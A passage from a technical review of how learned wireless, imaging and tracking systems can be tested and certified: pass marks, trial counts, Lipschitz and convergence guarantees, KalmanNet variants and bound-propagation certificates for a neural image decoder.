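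Whichever channels RAN4 picks, developers can add them to their training data once they are published, which turns a Case 2 test into a test on a known scenario. A verifier who wants evidence about unseen conditions has to withhold some test conditions from the developers, or draw conditions at random from the declared envelope after the developers have frozen the network.

### Choosing the pass mark

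Average error is the easiest pass mark to compute. For CSI, 3GPP uses the squared generalised cosine similarity, which compares the true channel direction v with the reconstructed direction v̂:

|v̂ᴴv|² / (‖v̂‖² · ‖v‖²)

A value of 1 means that the directions agree. For a phone with one antenna, the value is the share of the best possible received power that the phone gets when the base station aims its signal along v̂. An average of 0.9 could mean that every phone gets 90% of that power, a loss of about half a decibel that few users would notice, or that nine phones in ten get all of it and the tenth gets none.

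A fixed quantile gives more information about bad cases, but it puts no limit on the errors beyond it. For positioning, the usual figure is the horizontal error that the system stays within 90% of the time. A system that is off by half a metre in 95% of cases and by 50 metres in the rest scores 0.5 metres on this measure, although its average error is about 3 metres. A system that is always off by 1 metre scores worse, even though its average error is lower.

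*On the Combination of AI and Wireless Technologies* (2024) reports beam-choice accuracy above 90%, counting a choice as correct if its beam is within 1 dB of the best one. A correct choice therefore loses at most about a fifth of the received power. The remaining choices could lose far more, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how much.

Receiver studies often quote the SNR at which the block error rate falls to 10%. Radio networks commonly run near that rate because the phone can resend a lost block. Measuring it also takes relatively few blocks; with 2,200, the standard error of a 10% rate is about 0.6 percentage points. But the figure describes only one point on the curve of error rate against SNR. Two receivers that reach 10% at 6 dB get the same mark, even if one levels off at 3% however strong the signal and the other has no errors at 10 dB.

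Success at the final task is usually the most relevant measure. 3GPP's *6.3.3 4RX requirements* already specifies such a test for ordinary phones. The phone reports how the base station should weight its four antennas, the tester applies those weights, and the pass mark is set on the resulting throughput. Errors that don't affect the data don't count against the phone. But a task result depends on the whole chain, so a strong decoder can compensate for a poor channel estimate that would matter in another receiver.

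A sound pass mark for unseen conditions would combine a task measure with a limit on bad cases, and require the learned system to do at least as well as a classical method in the same trials. The verifier should set the pass mark before seeing any results, because almost any system passes on at least one measure when there are several to choose from.

### Why image scores miss small features

Average scores are especially misleading for images. The most common one, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE) over all pixels. With brightness running from 0 to 1, the formula is

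PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

A reconstruction that leaves out a lesion can have a higher PSNR than one that shows it. For example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels might contain a lesion of 5 by 5 pixels that is brighter than its surroundings by 0.2. A reconstruction that shows the lesion and has a typical error of 0.02 per pixel has a PSNR of 34.0 dB. Another that leaves out the lesion but has a slightly lower typical error of 0.019 has a PSNR of 34.2 dB.

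Averaging over the whole image dilutes the error from a missing lesion. The lesion occupies 25 of 65,536 pixels, so removing it changes the mean squared error by only 0.000015. Inventing a lesion of the same size and brightness in a healthy patient would change it by the same amount, so PSNR can't distinguish a missed feature from a hallucination. The structural similarity index, another common score, compares small windows and averages the results. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, the lesion overlaps about 0.3% of them. Even if their similarity dropped from 1 to 0, the average would fall by only about 0.003.

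Training on average squared error has the same weakness, because smoothing away a rare small feature barely raises the error. Qiu adds that where a measurement carries little information about part of an image, a network can fill the gap with whatever is probable given its training data. The result may look convincing even though it was not recovered from the measurement. A better test places a known feature in the image and scores only that region, or checks whether an observer can still find the feature, as task-based CT tests do.

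### The number of trials

Once each trial has a clear pass or fail, statistics give the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the verifier needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 requires 2,995 trials with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.00001 requires 299,572. The number of trials is approximately 3 divided by the limit on the failure rate. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 trials for the 0.001 limit, and the verifier must choose that plan before testing begins.

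A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.0005, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Developers who want to pass reliably need either a much better system or a larger test that allows some failures.

Running many trials is easier than making them independent. With one-millisecond slots, a phone on a table completes 299,572 slots in five minutes, but the channel hardly changes in that time. If a verifier records 100 slots at each of 30 locations, and all the slots at a location succeed or fail together, the 3,000 slots count as only 30 independent trials. With no failures, 30 trials show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

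The result also holds only for the distribution that the verifier sampled. Suppose a system always fails in road tunnels, where 1% of its use takes place. If none of the tests take place in tunnels, the system can pass the 0.001 test and still fail ten times as often as the limit allows. More trials from the same distribution would not reveal this.

Testing cannot, in practice, demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about software whose failure could kill people. Demonstrating fewer than one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They also examined two possible shortcuts. Extrapolating from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs still needs too much testing. Running several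 separately written programs relies on the assumption that they fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low rates without the same amount of testing.

The objection to assuming independence also applies to a learned receiver with a classical backup, because a deep fade in the signal can make both fail at once. If each fails on one block in a thousand, independence would imply a joint failure rate of one in a million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 3 million independent trials. Retraining the network adds to the trials needed, because the new network is a different system and the old failure-free trials no longer count as direct evidence about it.

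### Combinations of settings

These counts apply to one distribution of conditions, and an envelope contains many. Seven channel models, four speeds, two modulations, three pilot patterns and four delay spreads give

7 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 672 settings

Whoever states the envelope claims that the system works at all 672 combinations of parameter values. A verifier who starts from a baseline and varies one parameter at a time, as Elnashar did with DeepRx, tests 1 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 16 of them, or 2.4%.

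Running 2,995 trials in each of the 672 settings would take about 2 million trials, which may be feasible in a simulator but not in a hospital or a field trial. If no trial fails, the verifier can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001 in every setting. If any setting had a failure rate of 0.001 or more, it would have at most a 5% chance of getting through its own 2,995 trials without a failure, so the chance of every setting passing would also be at most 5%.

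Plans that test fewer settings can still do far better than varying one parameter at a time. A set of 28 well-chosen settings contains every pair of values, including every high speed with every modulation. It would expose any failure caused by two values together, provided the failure occurs often enough to show in the trials run. Covering every group of three values takes at least 112 settings.

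Another option is to screen all 672 settings with 29 trials each, or 19,488 in total. A setting that fails more than one time in ten then has at least a 95% chance of failing at least once during the screening. The verifier can then use the remaining trials on the settings that look weak or matter most.

Choosing settings at random also works well for finding severe failures. Suppose the system always fails in exactly one of the 672 settings, and nobody knows which. If all settings are equally likely to be the bad one, the one-at-a-time plan has a 2.4% chance of including it, however many trials it runs in each setting. If the verifier instead draws a setting at random for each of 2,995 trials, the chance of finding the failure is about 99%. That chance drops to about 36% if the system fails only one time in ten in the bad setting.

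## Designing a learned system so that part of its behaviour is bounded

Tests cover only some operating conditions, so designers also try to build in properties that hold for every input. They can limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes, force the output to agree with the measurements, place the network inside an iterative algorithm that provably converges, or keep a classical algorithm and let the network set one quantity in it. None of these choices alone bounds the error of the final estimate.

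### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a network F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(y) − F(y′)‖ ≤ L · ‖y − y′‖

holds for every pair of inputs y and y′. If L is 2, a change of length 0.1 in the data moves the output by at most 0.2, whatever the patient or the radio channel. A classical estimator that multiplies its data by 0.909 has an L of 0.909, which anyone can read off the formula.

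For a network, engineers usually work layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero, that never increases a difference. The layer therefore magnifies differences by at most the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The next layer magnifies the result by at most its own norm, and so on, which gives

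L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

This bound can be very loose, because the layers may stretch different directions. For example, two layers with the matrices diag(3, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 3) each have a norm of 3, so the bound is 9. But each coordinate is tripled by one layer and divided by ten by the other, so together the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.3, and the bound is 30 times the true value. For five such pairs in a row, the bound is 59,049 and the true value is about 0.002. Computing the exact constant isn't a general solution, because, as Pritchard and Parhi (2026) point out in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers*, this is NP-hard even for two layers.

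To get a small bound, designers have to keep every layer's norm low during training. Spectral normalisation does this by repeatedly dividing each weight matrix by an estimate of its norm. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers* that the usual version fails for convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image. It estimates the norm of a rearranged table of filter weights instead of the norm of the convolution. In a four-layer network where every norm should have been 1, the actual norms were 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, so their product was about 33 instead of 1.

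Ryu and colleagues' corrected version estimates the norm of the convolution itself, but it runs only one step of an iterative estimate per training step. This estimate never exceeds the true norm, so a normalised layer can still have a norm slightly above 1. A penalty on the constant, which researchers have also used to train a transmission decoder, discourages large values but does not rule them out. In either case, an auditor should recompute the norms of the finished network.

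Even a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows errors that matter to a patient. In the PSNR example, noise of 0.02 per pixel has a length of 5.12 over the image, while removing the 5 by 5 lesion changes the image by a length of only 1. A denoiser with a constant of 1 could therefore respond to ordinary noise by removing the lesion and stay well within its bound.

A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee accuracy, since a network that always outputs zero has a constant of 0, and it can even prevent accuracy. Suppose two signals differ by 1 but their data differ by only 0.1. An estimator with a constant of 1 produces outputs at most 0.1 apart, so it must be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of the signals. Recovering both exactly requires a constant of at least 10. Searches for worst-case inputs measure this trade-off between accuracy and stability in real networks.

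### Forcing agreement with the measurements

Data consistency uses something that the Lipschitz bound ignores, the known measuring operator A. The patterns that A maps to zero in an underdetermined scan form its null space. A null-space network can add only such patterns to a simple classical reconstruction:

x̂ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A) · N(A⁺y)

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which gives the smallest signal that fits the data, and N is the network. The factor I − A⁺A removes everything from the network's output that A could have measured. Since AA⁺A = A, multiplying this factor by A gives zero, so the network has no effect on the predicted measurements. These measurements therefore equal y exactly whenever some signal could produce y. This holds for every N, including an untrained one.

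In the simplest form of MRI, the formula keeps the Fourier coefficients that the scanner recorded, and the network fills in the rest. If the scanner records a quarter of the coefficients of a 256 by 256 image, the formula does not constrain the network's values for the other 49,152.

Suppose the true signal is (3, 4) and the scanner measures only the first coordinate. The pseudoinverse gives the classical reconstruction (3, 0), which is wrong by 4. If the network outputs (7, 9), the formula replaces the 7 with the measured 3 and keeps the 9. The result, (3, 9), agrees perfectly with the measurement but is wrong by 5. The network can thus hallucinate anything in the unmeasured part, and the result may be worse than using no network.

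Exact agreement with the measurements also reduces accuracy in the measured part, because the output reproduces the noise. When the signal and noise each have a variance of 1, exact agreement gives an average squared error of 1, twice that of the best linear estimator. This defeats the purpose of the network in low-dose CT, where noise is the main problem. Designers can instead require ‖Ax̂ − y‖ to stay below a limit ε, as in sparse recovery. The network can then remove noise from the measured part, but it can also remove real features that are no larger than the noise.

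The guarantee also depends on A being correct. MRI scanners record with several coils at once, and A includes the sensitivity of each coil at each point. For their knee reconstructions, Pritchard and Parhi estimated the sensitivities of 15 coils from the 30 central lines of each scan. If such an estimate is wrong, a data-consistent method has to distort the image to make it fit the data. A classical method that relies on the same A has the same problem. Pritchard and Parhi could not have detected this effect in their tests, because they simulated the measurements with the same estimated sensitivities that they used for reconstruction. A verifier should generate the test data with a different A from the one in the reconstruction software.

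### Putting a network inside a convergent iteration

Many classical reconstruction methods alternate between two steps, one that improves agreement with the data and one that makes the image more plausible. Plug-and-play methods replace the second step with a denoiser H, which is often a trained network. The simplest version repeats

x_{k+1} = H(x_k − α∇f(x_k))

where f measures disagreement with the data, usually ½‖y − Ax‖², ∇f is its gradient, and α is a step size. Engineers can train H on clean images with artificial noise and then use it with any scanner whose A they know.

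Ryu and colleagues proved that the iteration settles under two conditions. First, the correction made by the denoiser, H(x) − x, must have a Lipschitz constant of at most ε. Second, f must curve upwards in every direction, with a curvature between μ and M, where μ is greater than zero. A suitable α then exists if

ε < 2μ / (M − μ)

The proof tracks the distance between two starting images as the same iteration is applied to both. The gradient step multiplies this distance by at most the larger of |1 − αμ| and |1 − αM|, and the denoiser multiplies it by at most 1 + ε. If the product of these two bounds, δ, is below 1, every round brings the images closer. All starting images then lead to the same fixed point, an image that the iteration leaves unchanged. With μ = 1, M = 3 and α = 0.5, the gradient step at least halves the distance. A denoiser with ε = 0.5 makes δ equal to 0.75, and after 20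 rounds the distance to the fixed point is at most about 0.3% of its initial value.

The same argument limits how far the final image moves when the data change, by a factor of at most

(1 + ε) · α · ‖A‖ / (1 − δ)

In the example, ‖A‖ is √3 and the factor is about 5.2. Convergence of this kind therefore gives the whole reconstruction a Lipschitz bound, which has the same limitations as any other Lipschitz bound.

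Convergence does not guarantee accuracy, because the fixed point depends on the denoiser. For example, a faulty denoiser might add the same faint lesion b to every image. Its correction never varies, so ε is 0, the best possible value. If A leaves the image unchanged and α is 0.5, the iteration converges to y + 2b, which is the noisy data plus a lesion twice as strong as b. Ryu and colleagues state that their theory concerns only convergence. In their tests on images with simulated photon noise, the same constrained four-layer network reached 18.8 dB in one plug-and-play algorithm and 22.7 dB in another that used a different step size.

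The curvature condition also excludes many scans. If A maps a pattern to zero, f is flat in that direction, so μ is zero and no positive ε is small enough. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out compressed sensing, but they tested their method on simulated MRI data with 30% of the measurements. The theorem does not cover those experiments, but they still give evidence about unseen conditions, because the networks were trained only on ordinary photographs.

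On a brain image with randomly chosen measurements, a classical method that favours piecewise constant images reached 16.92 dB. Plug-and-play reached 19.86 dB with an unconstrained 17-layer network and 19.91 dB with the constrained version, so the constraint did not reduce accuracy here. BM3D, a denoiser that uses no neural network, reached 19.61 dB in the same iteration, so most of the improvement over the classical method came from the iteration rather than from learning. On the only other test image, a bust, BM3D did slightly better than the constrained network.

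Confirming that a denoiser meets the condition on ε is also hard. Ryu and colleagues compared the denoiser's corrections at images from actual runs and calculated the ratio that ε is meant to bound. The largest ratio they observed is only a lower bound on ε. That was enough to prove that BM3D violates the condition, but no such measurement can prove that a network satisfies it.

Pritchard and Parhi avoid the problem by building the guarantee into the network's architecture. They start with a network that turns an image into a single number and is convex by construction, meaning that its graph never curves downwards. They add a small quadratic term and use the gradient of the sum as the denoiser. A classical theorem shows that such a gradient is always a proximal operator. This means that, for any input z, it returns the x that minimises

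φ(x) + ½‖x − z‖²

for some fixed penalty φ. For one number, the linear estimator with gain 1/1.1 is the gradient of the convex function z²/2.2, and its penalty is 0.05x². The coefficient is half the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.1 that the engineer assumed. In a network the penalty exists too, but nobody can read the assumptions from it so easily.

The iteration then minimises an explicit objective, αf + φ. Under mild technical conditions and with a small enough step size, it converges to a critical point, where the gradient of the objective is zero. This guarantee doesn't require μ to be positive, so it covers MRI scans with missing measurements. It also doesn't depend on the training data, so it holds under unseen conditions and even for a badly trained network.

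The guarantee requires a more restricted network, and convex architectures can't represent every denoiser well. In the CT experiments, the learned penalty was too strong, and image quality got worse after too many rounds. Pritchard and Parhi show the basic method's CT images after 10 rounds and its MRI images after 100. If the CT image is better after 10 rounds than at convergence, the theorem applies to the worse image. Averaging the denoiser's output with its input weakens the penalty and preserves the guarantee. But Pritchard and Parhi chose the averaging weight based on reconstruction quality, and a hospital would need reference images to do the same for its own patients.

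A small change in the software can also void the guarantee. An earlier study of this type of network applied a 128 by 128 version to overlapping windows of a larger CT image and averaged the results. Pritchard and Parhi point out that the combined operation is no longer a proximal operator, although the network itself is unchanged.

Deep unfolding, also called unrolling, stops the iteration after a fixed number of rounds. If every round is the same contraction with δ = 0.75, the distance to the fixed point after ten rounds is at most 5.6% of the initial distance. But the rounds often have their own trained parameters, in which case they may not share a fixed point. Multiplying the rounds' Lipschitz constants still bounds the effect of input changes. Ten rounds that each magnify differences by a factor of up to 1.1 could together magnify them by a factor of 2.6.

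### Learning only the Kalman gain

The Kalman filter computes its gain, the fraction of the innovation that it adds to the prediction, from noise covariances that engineers often don't know. KalmanNet keeps the filter's prediction and correction steps but takes the gain from a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics*, write its update as

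x̂_t = f(x̂_{t−1}) + K_t · (y_t − h(f(x̂_{t−1})))

Here f is the engineer's equation for how the state changes, h is the measurement equation, and K_t is the learned gain. The formula guarantees that if a measurement matches its prediction exactly, the estimate stays at the prediction, whatever gain the network produces. An engineer can also record the gain and compare it with a classical one.

But the structure doesn't limit the gain K. Suppose the filter estimates a single constant that it measures directly. Each update then multiplies the previous error by 1 − K. A gain of 0.9 cuts the error to a tenth at every step, while a gain of 3 doubles it and reverses its sign.

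A learned gain can also make a filter rely too heavily on its measurements. Ko and Shafieezadeh (2026), in *Unscented KalmanNet*, simulated a radar tracking a turning target, with a large extra error in one measurement out of ten. On the clean measurements, KalmanNet had a typical position error of 53 metres, against 90 metres for a classical unscented Kalman filter, a version for nonlinear equations. On the corrupted measurements, KalmanNet's error was 355 metres, against 115 for the classical filter, which was also more accurate over the whole test. KalmanNet followed the radar readings almost exactly, including the corrupted ones. Its training data contained the same kind of corrupted measurements, so distribution shift was not the cause.

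The original KalmanNet doesn't report an error covariance either. Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive KalmanNet*, added one. For a single number, they start from

P = (1 − K)² · P_pred + K² · R

where P_pred is the error variance of the prediction and R is the noise variance. This is the same error formula as for a linear estimator with an arbitrary gain. Since the noise variances are unknown, a second network learns the part of P that depends on them, in a form that can't be negative. P is therefore always a possible variance, but not necessarily the right one. The formula also assumes that the gain doesn't depend on the current noise. In Recursive KalmanNet it does, because the innovation is one of the gain network's inputs, so the result is only an approximation.

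Training minimises the average of e²/P + ln P, where e is the actual error. The first term penalises overconfidence and the second penalises excessive caution. The average is lowest when P equals the mean squared error, but only for the training data.

Recursive KalmanNet's stated covariances were accurate when the test noise resembled the training noise. Mortada and colleagues divided the squared errors by the stated covariance, which should give an average of 2 for their two-number state, and got 1.9 to 2.2 at five noise levels. An earlier design, Cholesky KalmanNet, gave 3.2 to 27. A classical filter that used the average noise variance gave 2.0 at every level, and its squared error was at most 1.2 dB higher than Recursive KalmanNet's.

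In *Recursive KalmanNet*, the same group (Falcon, Mortada and colleagues, 2025) then tested the design on noise unlike the training noise. They simulated an object moving at nearly constant speed, and the standard deviation of the measurement noise jumped from 0.35 to 1.75 at step 75. One network had trained on exactly this jump. Two others had trained only on constant noise, one with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.5 and the other with about 0.19 and 1.91. The table gives the squared error in dB (lower is better) and the normalised error, which should be 2.

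| Filter | Error at step 70 | Normalised error at step 70 | Error at step 80 | Normalised error at step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the true noise variance | −14 | 2.1 | −9.7 | 1.9 |
| Kalman filter with the variance fixed at 1 | −12 | 1.1 | −4.9 | 2.5 |
| Network trained on the jump | −14 | 1.9 | −8.1 | 2.1 |
| Network trained on 0.6 and 1.5 | −14 | 1.4 | −4.2 | 3.3 |
| Network trained on 0.19 and 1.91 | −14 | 3.2 | −4.3 | 2.8 |

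With 1,000 test runs, chance would move the normalised error by only about 0.06, so the two networks trained without the jump clearly reported wrong covariances. Before the jump, their mistakes depended on the training noise. The network whose quietest training noise was 0.6 reported covariances that were too large at 0.35, while the one trained with noise of 0.19 reported covariances that were too small. Falcon and colleagues conclude that the networks remained accurate and only the covariances became unreliable.

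The table supports the first half of that conclusion only before the jump. Five steps after the jump, both networks had about three and a half times the squared error of the correctly set Kalman filter, and were slightly worse than the filter with a wrong fixed variance. They later recovered, and their gains typically settled near the optimal value, although neither was trained on changing noise. The fixed filter's gain never adapted. These results are for a linear system with correct equations, where only the noise changed.

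Ko and Shafieezadeh's Unscented KalmanNet limits what its learned part can change. One network rescales the assumed noise variances, by a factor between 0.1 and 50 in their implementation. Another adds a correction to the classical gain, each entry of which is capped at a fixed multiple of the classical gain's overall size. When estimating a single number with a prediction variance of 1 and an assumed noise variance of 0.1, the first limit keeps the classical gain between 0.17 and 0.99 for every possible input. The limits apply only to the gain and the variances, so the estimate can still be wrong if the equations are wrong.

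In the radar test, this design had the lowest overall error, 76 metres. On clean measurements, however, its error was 74 metres, about 40% higher than KalmanNet's, probably because it stays close to the classical gain.

Its training also rewards covariances that match the actual errors. Ko and Shafieezadeh tested this on 11 recorded indoor drone flights, training on ten and testing on the remaining one each time. The new filter's 95% region contained the true state 91.2% of the time, compared with 53.9% for Bayesian KalmanNet, which estimates uncertainty by randomly varying the network's parameters, and 2.8% for the classical filter. The classical filter used fixed noise settings, which an engineer could have tuned on the same ten flights, so its low score mainly reflects poor settings. The new filter was still somewhat overconfident. Its normalised error was 1.82, when it should be 1 on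 this version of the measure. The flights all came from one indoor dataset, so they are a mild test of unseen conditions.

Results on road traffic are less encouraging. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026), a Mercedes-Benz study, added a learned covariance to filters that track vehicles and pedestrians with several sensors. On two public datasets, 56 to 77% of these filters' position errors fell inside the range that should contain 90%. For the two classical trackers, the share was only 33 to 45%, but they had not been tuned intensively for these data.

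On the larger dataset, the normalised position error of the most elaborate learned filter had a median of 0.44, when correct covariances would give about 1.4. Its mean was 4.5 instead of 2, even without the largest 5% of values. Most errors were therefore much smaller than the filter's covariances implied, and a minority were much larger. Increasing all the covariances by the same factor would help with the large errors, but it would make the covariances for the small errors, which are already too large, even larger.

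Other new variants learn more of the filter. Oh and colleagues' Blind-KalmanNet is for systems whose equation of motion is unknown. It learns the prediction as well as the gain and keeps only the measurement equation. A measurement that matches the prediction still leaves the prediction unchanged, but the prediction itself now depends on training data.

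## Proving output bounds for a trained network

A verifier can try to calculate how large a trained network's output error could be over a stated set of inputs. If the calculation succeeds, the result is a certificate, a proof that the error stays below a stated value for every input in the set. Because a certificate covers only that set, its bound can be much tighter than one based on a Lipschitz constant, which has to hold everywhere.

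### Carrying an interval through the layers

The simplest method is interval bound propagation. The verifier replaces each input number with an interval, then computes, layer by layer, an interval for each neuron that contains every value the neuron can take. In a typical layer, an affine step multiplies the inputs by weights and adds constants, and then a ReLU step replaces negative results with zero.

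Suppose a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1. Because x₂ has a negative weight, z is largest when x₁ is at its maximum and x₂ at its minimum, which gives 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5. The opposite choice gives the minimum, 0 − 3 + 1 = −2. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so the verifier applies it to the two endpoints and gets the interval [0, 1.5]. The next layer takes intervals like this one as its inputs, and the last layer yields an interval that contains the network's output for every input in the set.

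The output interval can be far too wide, because the method ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. But if x lies in [0.9, 1.1], each neuron gets the interval [0.9, 1.1], and subtracting them gives

[0.9 − 1.1, 1.1 − 0.9] = [−0.2, 0.2]

In a deep network, every layer can add slack of this kind and magnify the slack from earlier layers.

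### Linear relaxation and complete verifiers

Linear relaxation keeps track of the dependence by bounding each neuron with two linear functions of the network's input instead of two numbers. If the input to a ReLU is always positive, the ReLU changes nothing and the linear functions are exact. In the example, both neurons equal x, so the verifier subtracts x from x and gets exactly 0.

A ReLU whose input z can have either sign needs an approximation. If z lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive, then

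αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If x in the example now ranges over [−1, 1], the upper line is (x + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α at 0 or 1, this expression reaches 1, which is no better than interval propagation. With α at 0.5, the x terms cancel and the limit drops to 0.5. The lower limit is −0.5 by symmetry.

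DeepPoly, a common form of linear relaxation, sets each slope to 0 or 1 by a simple rule. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the optimisation at any point and the bound will still hold.

Even the best slope gives an interval of [−0.5, 0.5] in the example, although the true output is 0. Interval propagation, DeepPoly and α-CROWN are therefore incomplete verifiers. They prove a claim if their bound is tight enough and otherwise return "unknown", whether or not the claim is true.

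A complete verifier continues by splitting the problem into cases. When x is at least 0, both neurons in the example equal x, and when x is at most 0, both equal 0. The output is 0 in each case, so two proofs give the exact answer. With enough time, a complete verifier either proves the claim or finds an input that violates it. But each neuron of uncertain sign can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion. Practical tools compute linear bounds after each split and drop the cases where the bounds prove the claim.

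### A certified image decoder

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a learned system that sends images by radio. An encoder network turns an image into a list of complex-valued symbols, and a decoder network turns the received symbols back into an image. The two networks replace image compression and error-correcting codes. The largest version has 143,400 parameters and sends a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 256 symbols, so its decoder has 512 real inputs.

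Each certificate concerns one image. Le and colleagues run the encoder on the image to obtain the transmitted symbols s, and then define the set of symbols that could arrive:

ŝ = h · s + n

The noise n may take any value within three standard deviations on each symbol's real and imaginary axes. The average symbol power is 1, so the standard deviation per axis is √(1/(2 · SNR)). At 30 dB, the set allows noise of up to 0.067 per axis. At 10 dB, it allows up to 0.67, almost as much as the signal's typical size of 0.71 per axis.

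The factor h represents the phase error that remains after the receiver estimates and corrects for the channel. It rotates the symbols by an angle of at most δ. Le and colleagues assume that the receiver corrects the amplitude exactly. If it left the amplitude 10% too high, a symbol of magnitude 1 would move by 0.1, which at 30 dB would put it outside the noise range even with no noise added.

The error measure is the mean absolute difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. It replaces the more usual PSNR because the absolute difference |r| equals ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r), so the verifier can treat the error calculation as part of the network.

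They also had to change the decoder, because existing tools could not handle the layers that enlarge the image (transposed convolutions). They retrained it with simpler layers, which changed the PSNR by at most 0.35 dB. The original activation function, unlike ReLU, has a small learned slope for negative inputs. Replacing it with ReLU would have lowered the PSNR by about 2 dB, so they kept the original function and derived new linear bounds for it.

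For the largest decoder, the first certificates were useless because the certified error was above 1 at every SNR from 10 to 30 dB, and no pixel can be wrong by more than 1. Le and colleagues then trained the decoder further with a penalty on an upper bound for its Lipschitz constant, which fell from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified error dropped to 0.85 at 10 dB and 0.08 at 30 dB. But the further training also lowered the PSNR by 2.01 dB, which raised the mean squared error by almost 60%.

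The bound of 0.85 at 10 dB is still useless, because a decoder that ignored the signal and always output mid-grey would have an error of at most 0.5 on any image. This is the only certified SNR within the training range of 1 to 13 dB. The strong certificate at 30 dB is a guarantee under unseen conditions, but these are easier than the training conditions because the signal is much cleaner.

Bound propagation contributes a lot beyond the smaller Lipschitz constant. At 30 dB, the corners of the noise set lie 1.52 from its centre. With a constant of 25.5 and 3,072 pixel values, the Lipschitz bound alone would limit the typical change per value to 0.70, while the certificate limits the total error, including compression loss, to 0.08.

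Like PSNR, the measure averages over the whole image. An error of 0.08 could come from a single 9-by-9-pixel block turning from black to white while the rest of the image is perfect, so the certificate wouldn't rule out a missing or invented object of that size.

### One phase rotation for all symbols

The phase error caused the loosest bounds at first. In the assumed channel, all symbols rotate together. With δ at 10 degrees, rotation can move a symbol of magnitude 1 by up to 0.174, and the obvious way to cover this is to widen the interval on each axis by that amount. But the widened intervals also include cases where one symbol rotates by +10 degrees and its neighbour by −10.

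Suppose two transmitted symbols both equal 1 and the decoder subtracts their imaginary parts. A shared rotation by θ turns both imaginary parts into sin θ, so the difference is always 0. Bounding each imaginary part with a separate interval allows a difference of up to 0.35. This is the same kind of looseness as in the ReLU example.

Le and colleagues avoided it by making h an input to the verifier. For a known image, the symbols s are fixed, so h · s is a linear function of the real and imaginary parts of h. They added this function as an extra layer before the decoder. These two numbers then describe the phase error of all 256 symbols.

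For the smallest decoder at 20 dB, increasing the phase error from 0 to 10 degrees raised the certified error from 0.32 to 0.52 with separate intervals, but only to 0.33 with a shared rotation. For the largest decoder, using a shared rotation instead of separate intervals lowered the median certified error over all SNRs and phase errors from 0.46 to 0.27.

They also counted how many claims they could certify for the largest decoder at 10 degrees. Ten images, five SNRs and seven error limits from 0.25 to 0.40 gave 350 claims for each way of describing the phase error. They certified 192 claims when they described the phase error as a shared rotation, and 19 when they described it with separate intervals. The claims are not independent, because a bound below 0.25 meets all seven limits, so the 192 successes could come from as few as 28 of the 50 combinations of image and SNR.

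None of the methods certified any of the claims without the Lipschitz penalty. Interval propagation certified none even with it. DeepPoly and α-CROWN certified the same claims as each other, so α-CROWN's optimisation of the slopes made no difference at these limits. Each DeepPoly run took about a tenth of a second.

Using a shared rotation also assumes that the receiver leaves the same phase error on every symbol. Many receivers correct each frequency separately, using a channel estimate interpolated between pilots. This can leave a different phase error on each symbol, and the certificate then covers the differences only if they fit within the noise range.

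### The test over the air

Le and colleagues tested the certificates on two small software-defined radios, with a receiver that interpolates its channel estimate in this way. They measured the link with 300 test frames and found an SNR of 27.4 dB. They set δ to 5.4 degrees, the 99th percentile of the phase errors measured on individual frequencies. They then sent ten images 30 times each. The largest error in these 300 transmissions was 0.082, and the certified bound for that image was 0.128. For each of the ten images, the largest observed error was between 38% and 65% of that image's bound.

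δ was chosen so that about 1% of phase errors exceed it, which is two to three of the 256 symbols in a typical frame. These errors don't necessarily put the frame outside the certified set, because noise causes part of the measured phase error and the set allows for noise separately. But the measurements don't show that every frame was inside the set.

The repeated transmissions added little evidence. For each image, the 99th percentile and the maximum error differed by at most 0.0001, so the 300 frames are closer to ten independent trials. Random noise also hardly ever comes near the worst point of a 512-dimensional set. The test could have exposed a serious mistake in the channel model or the software, but it cannot show whether the true worst case is near 0.128 or far below it.

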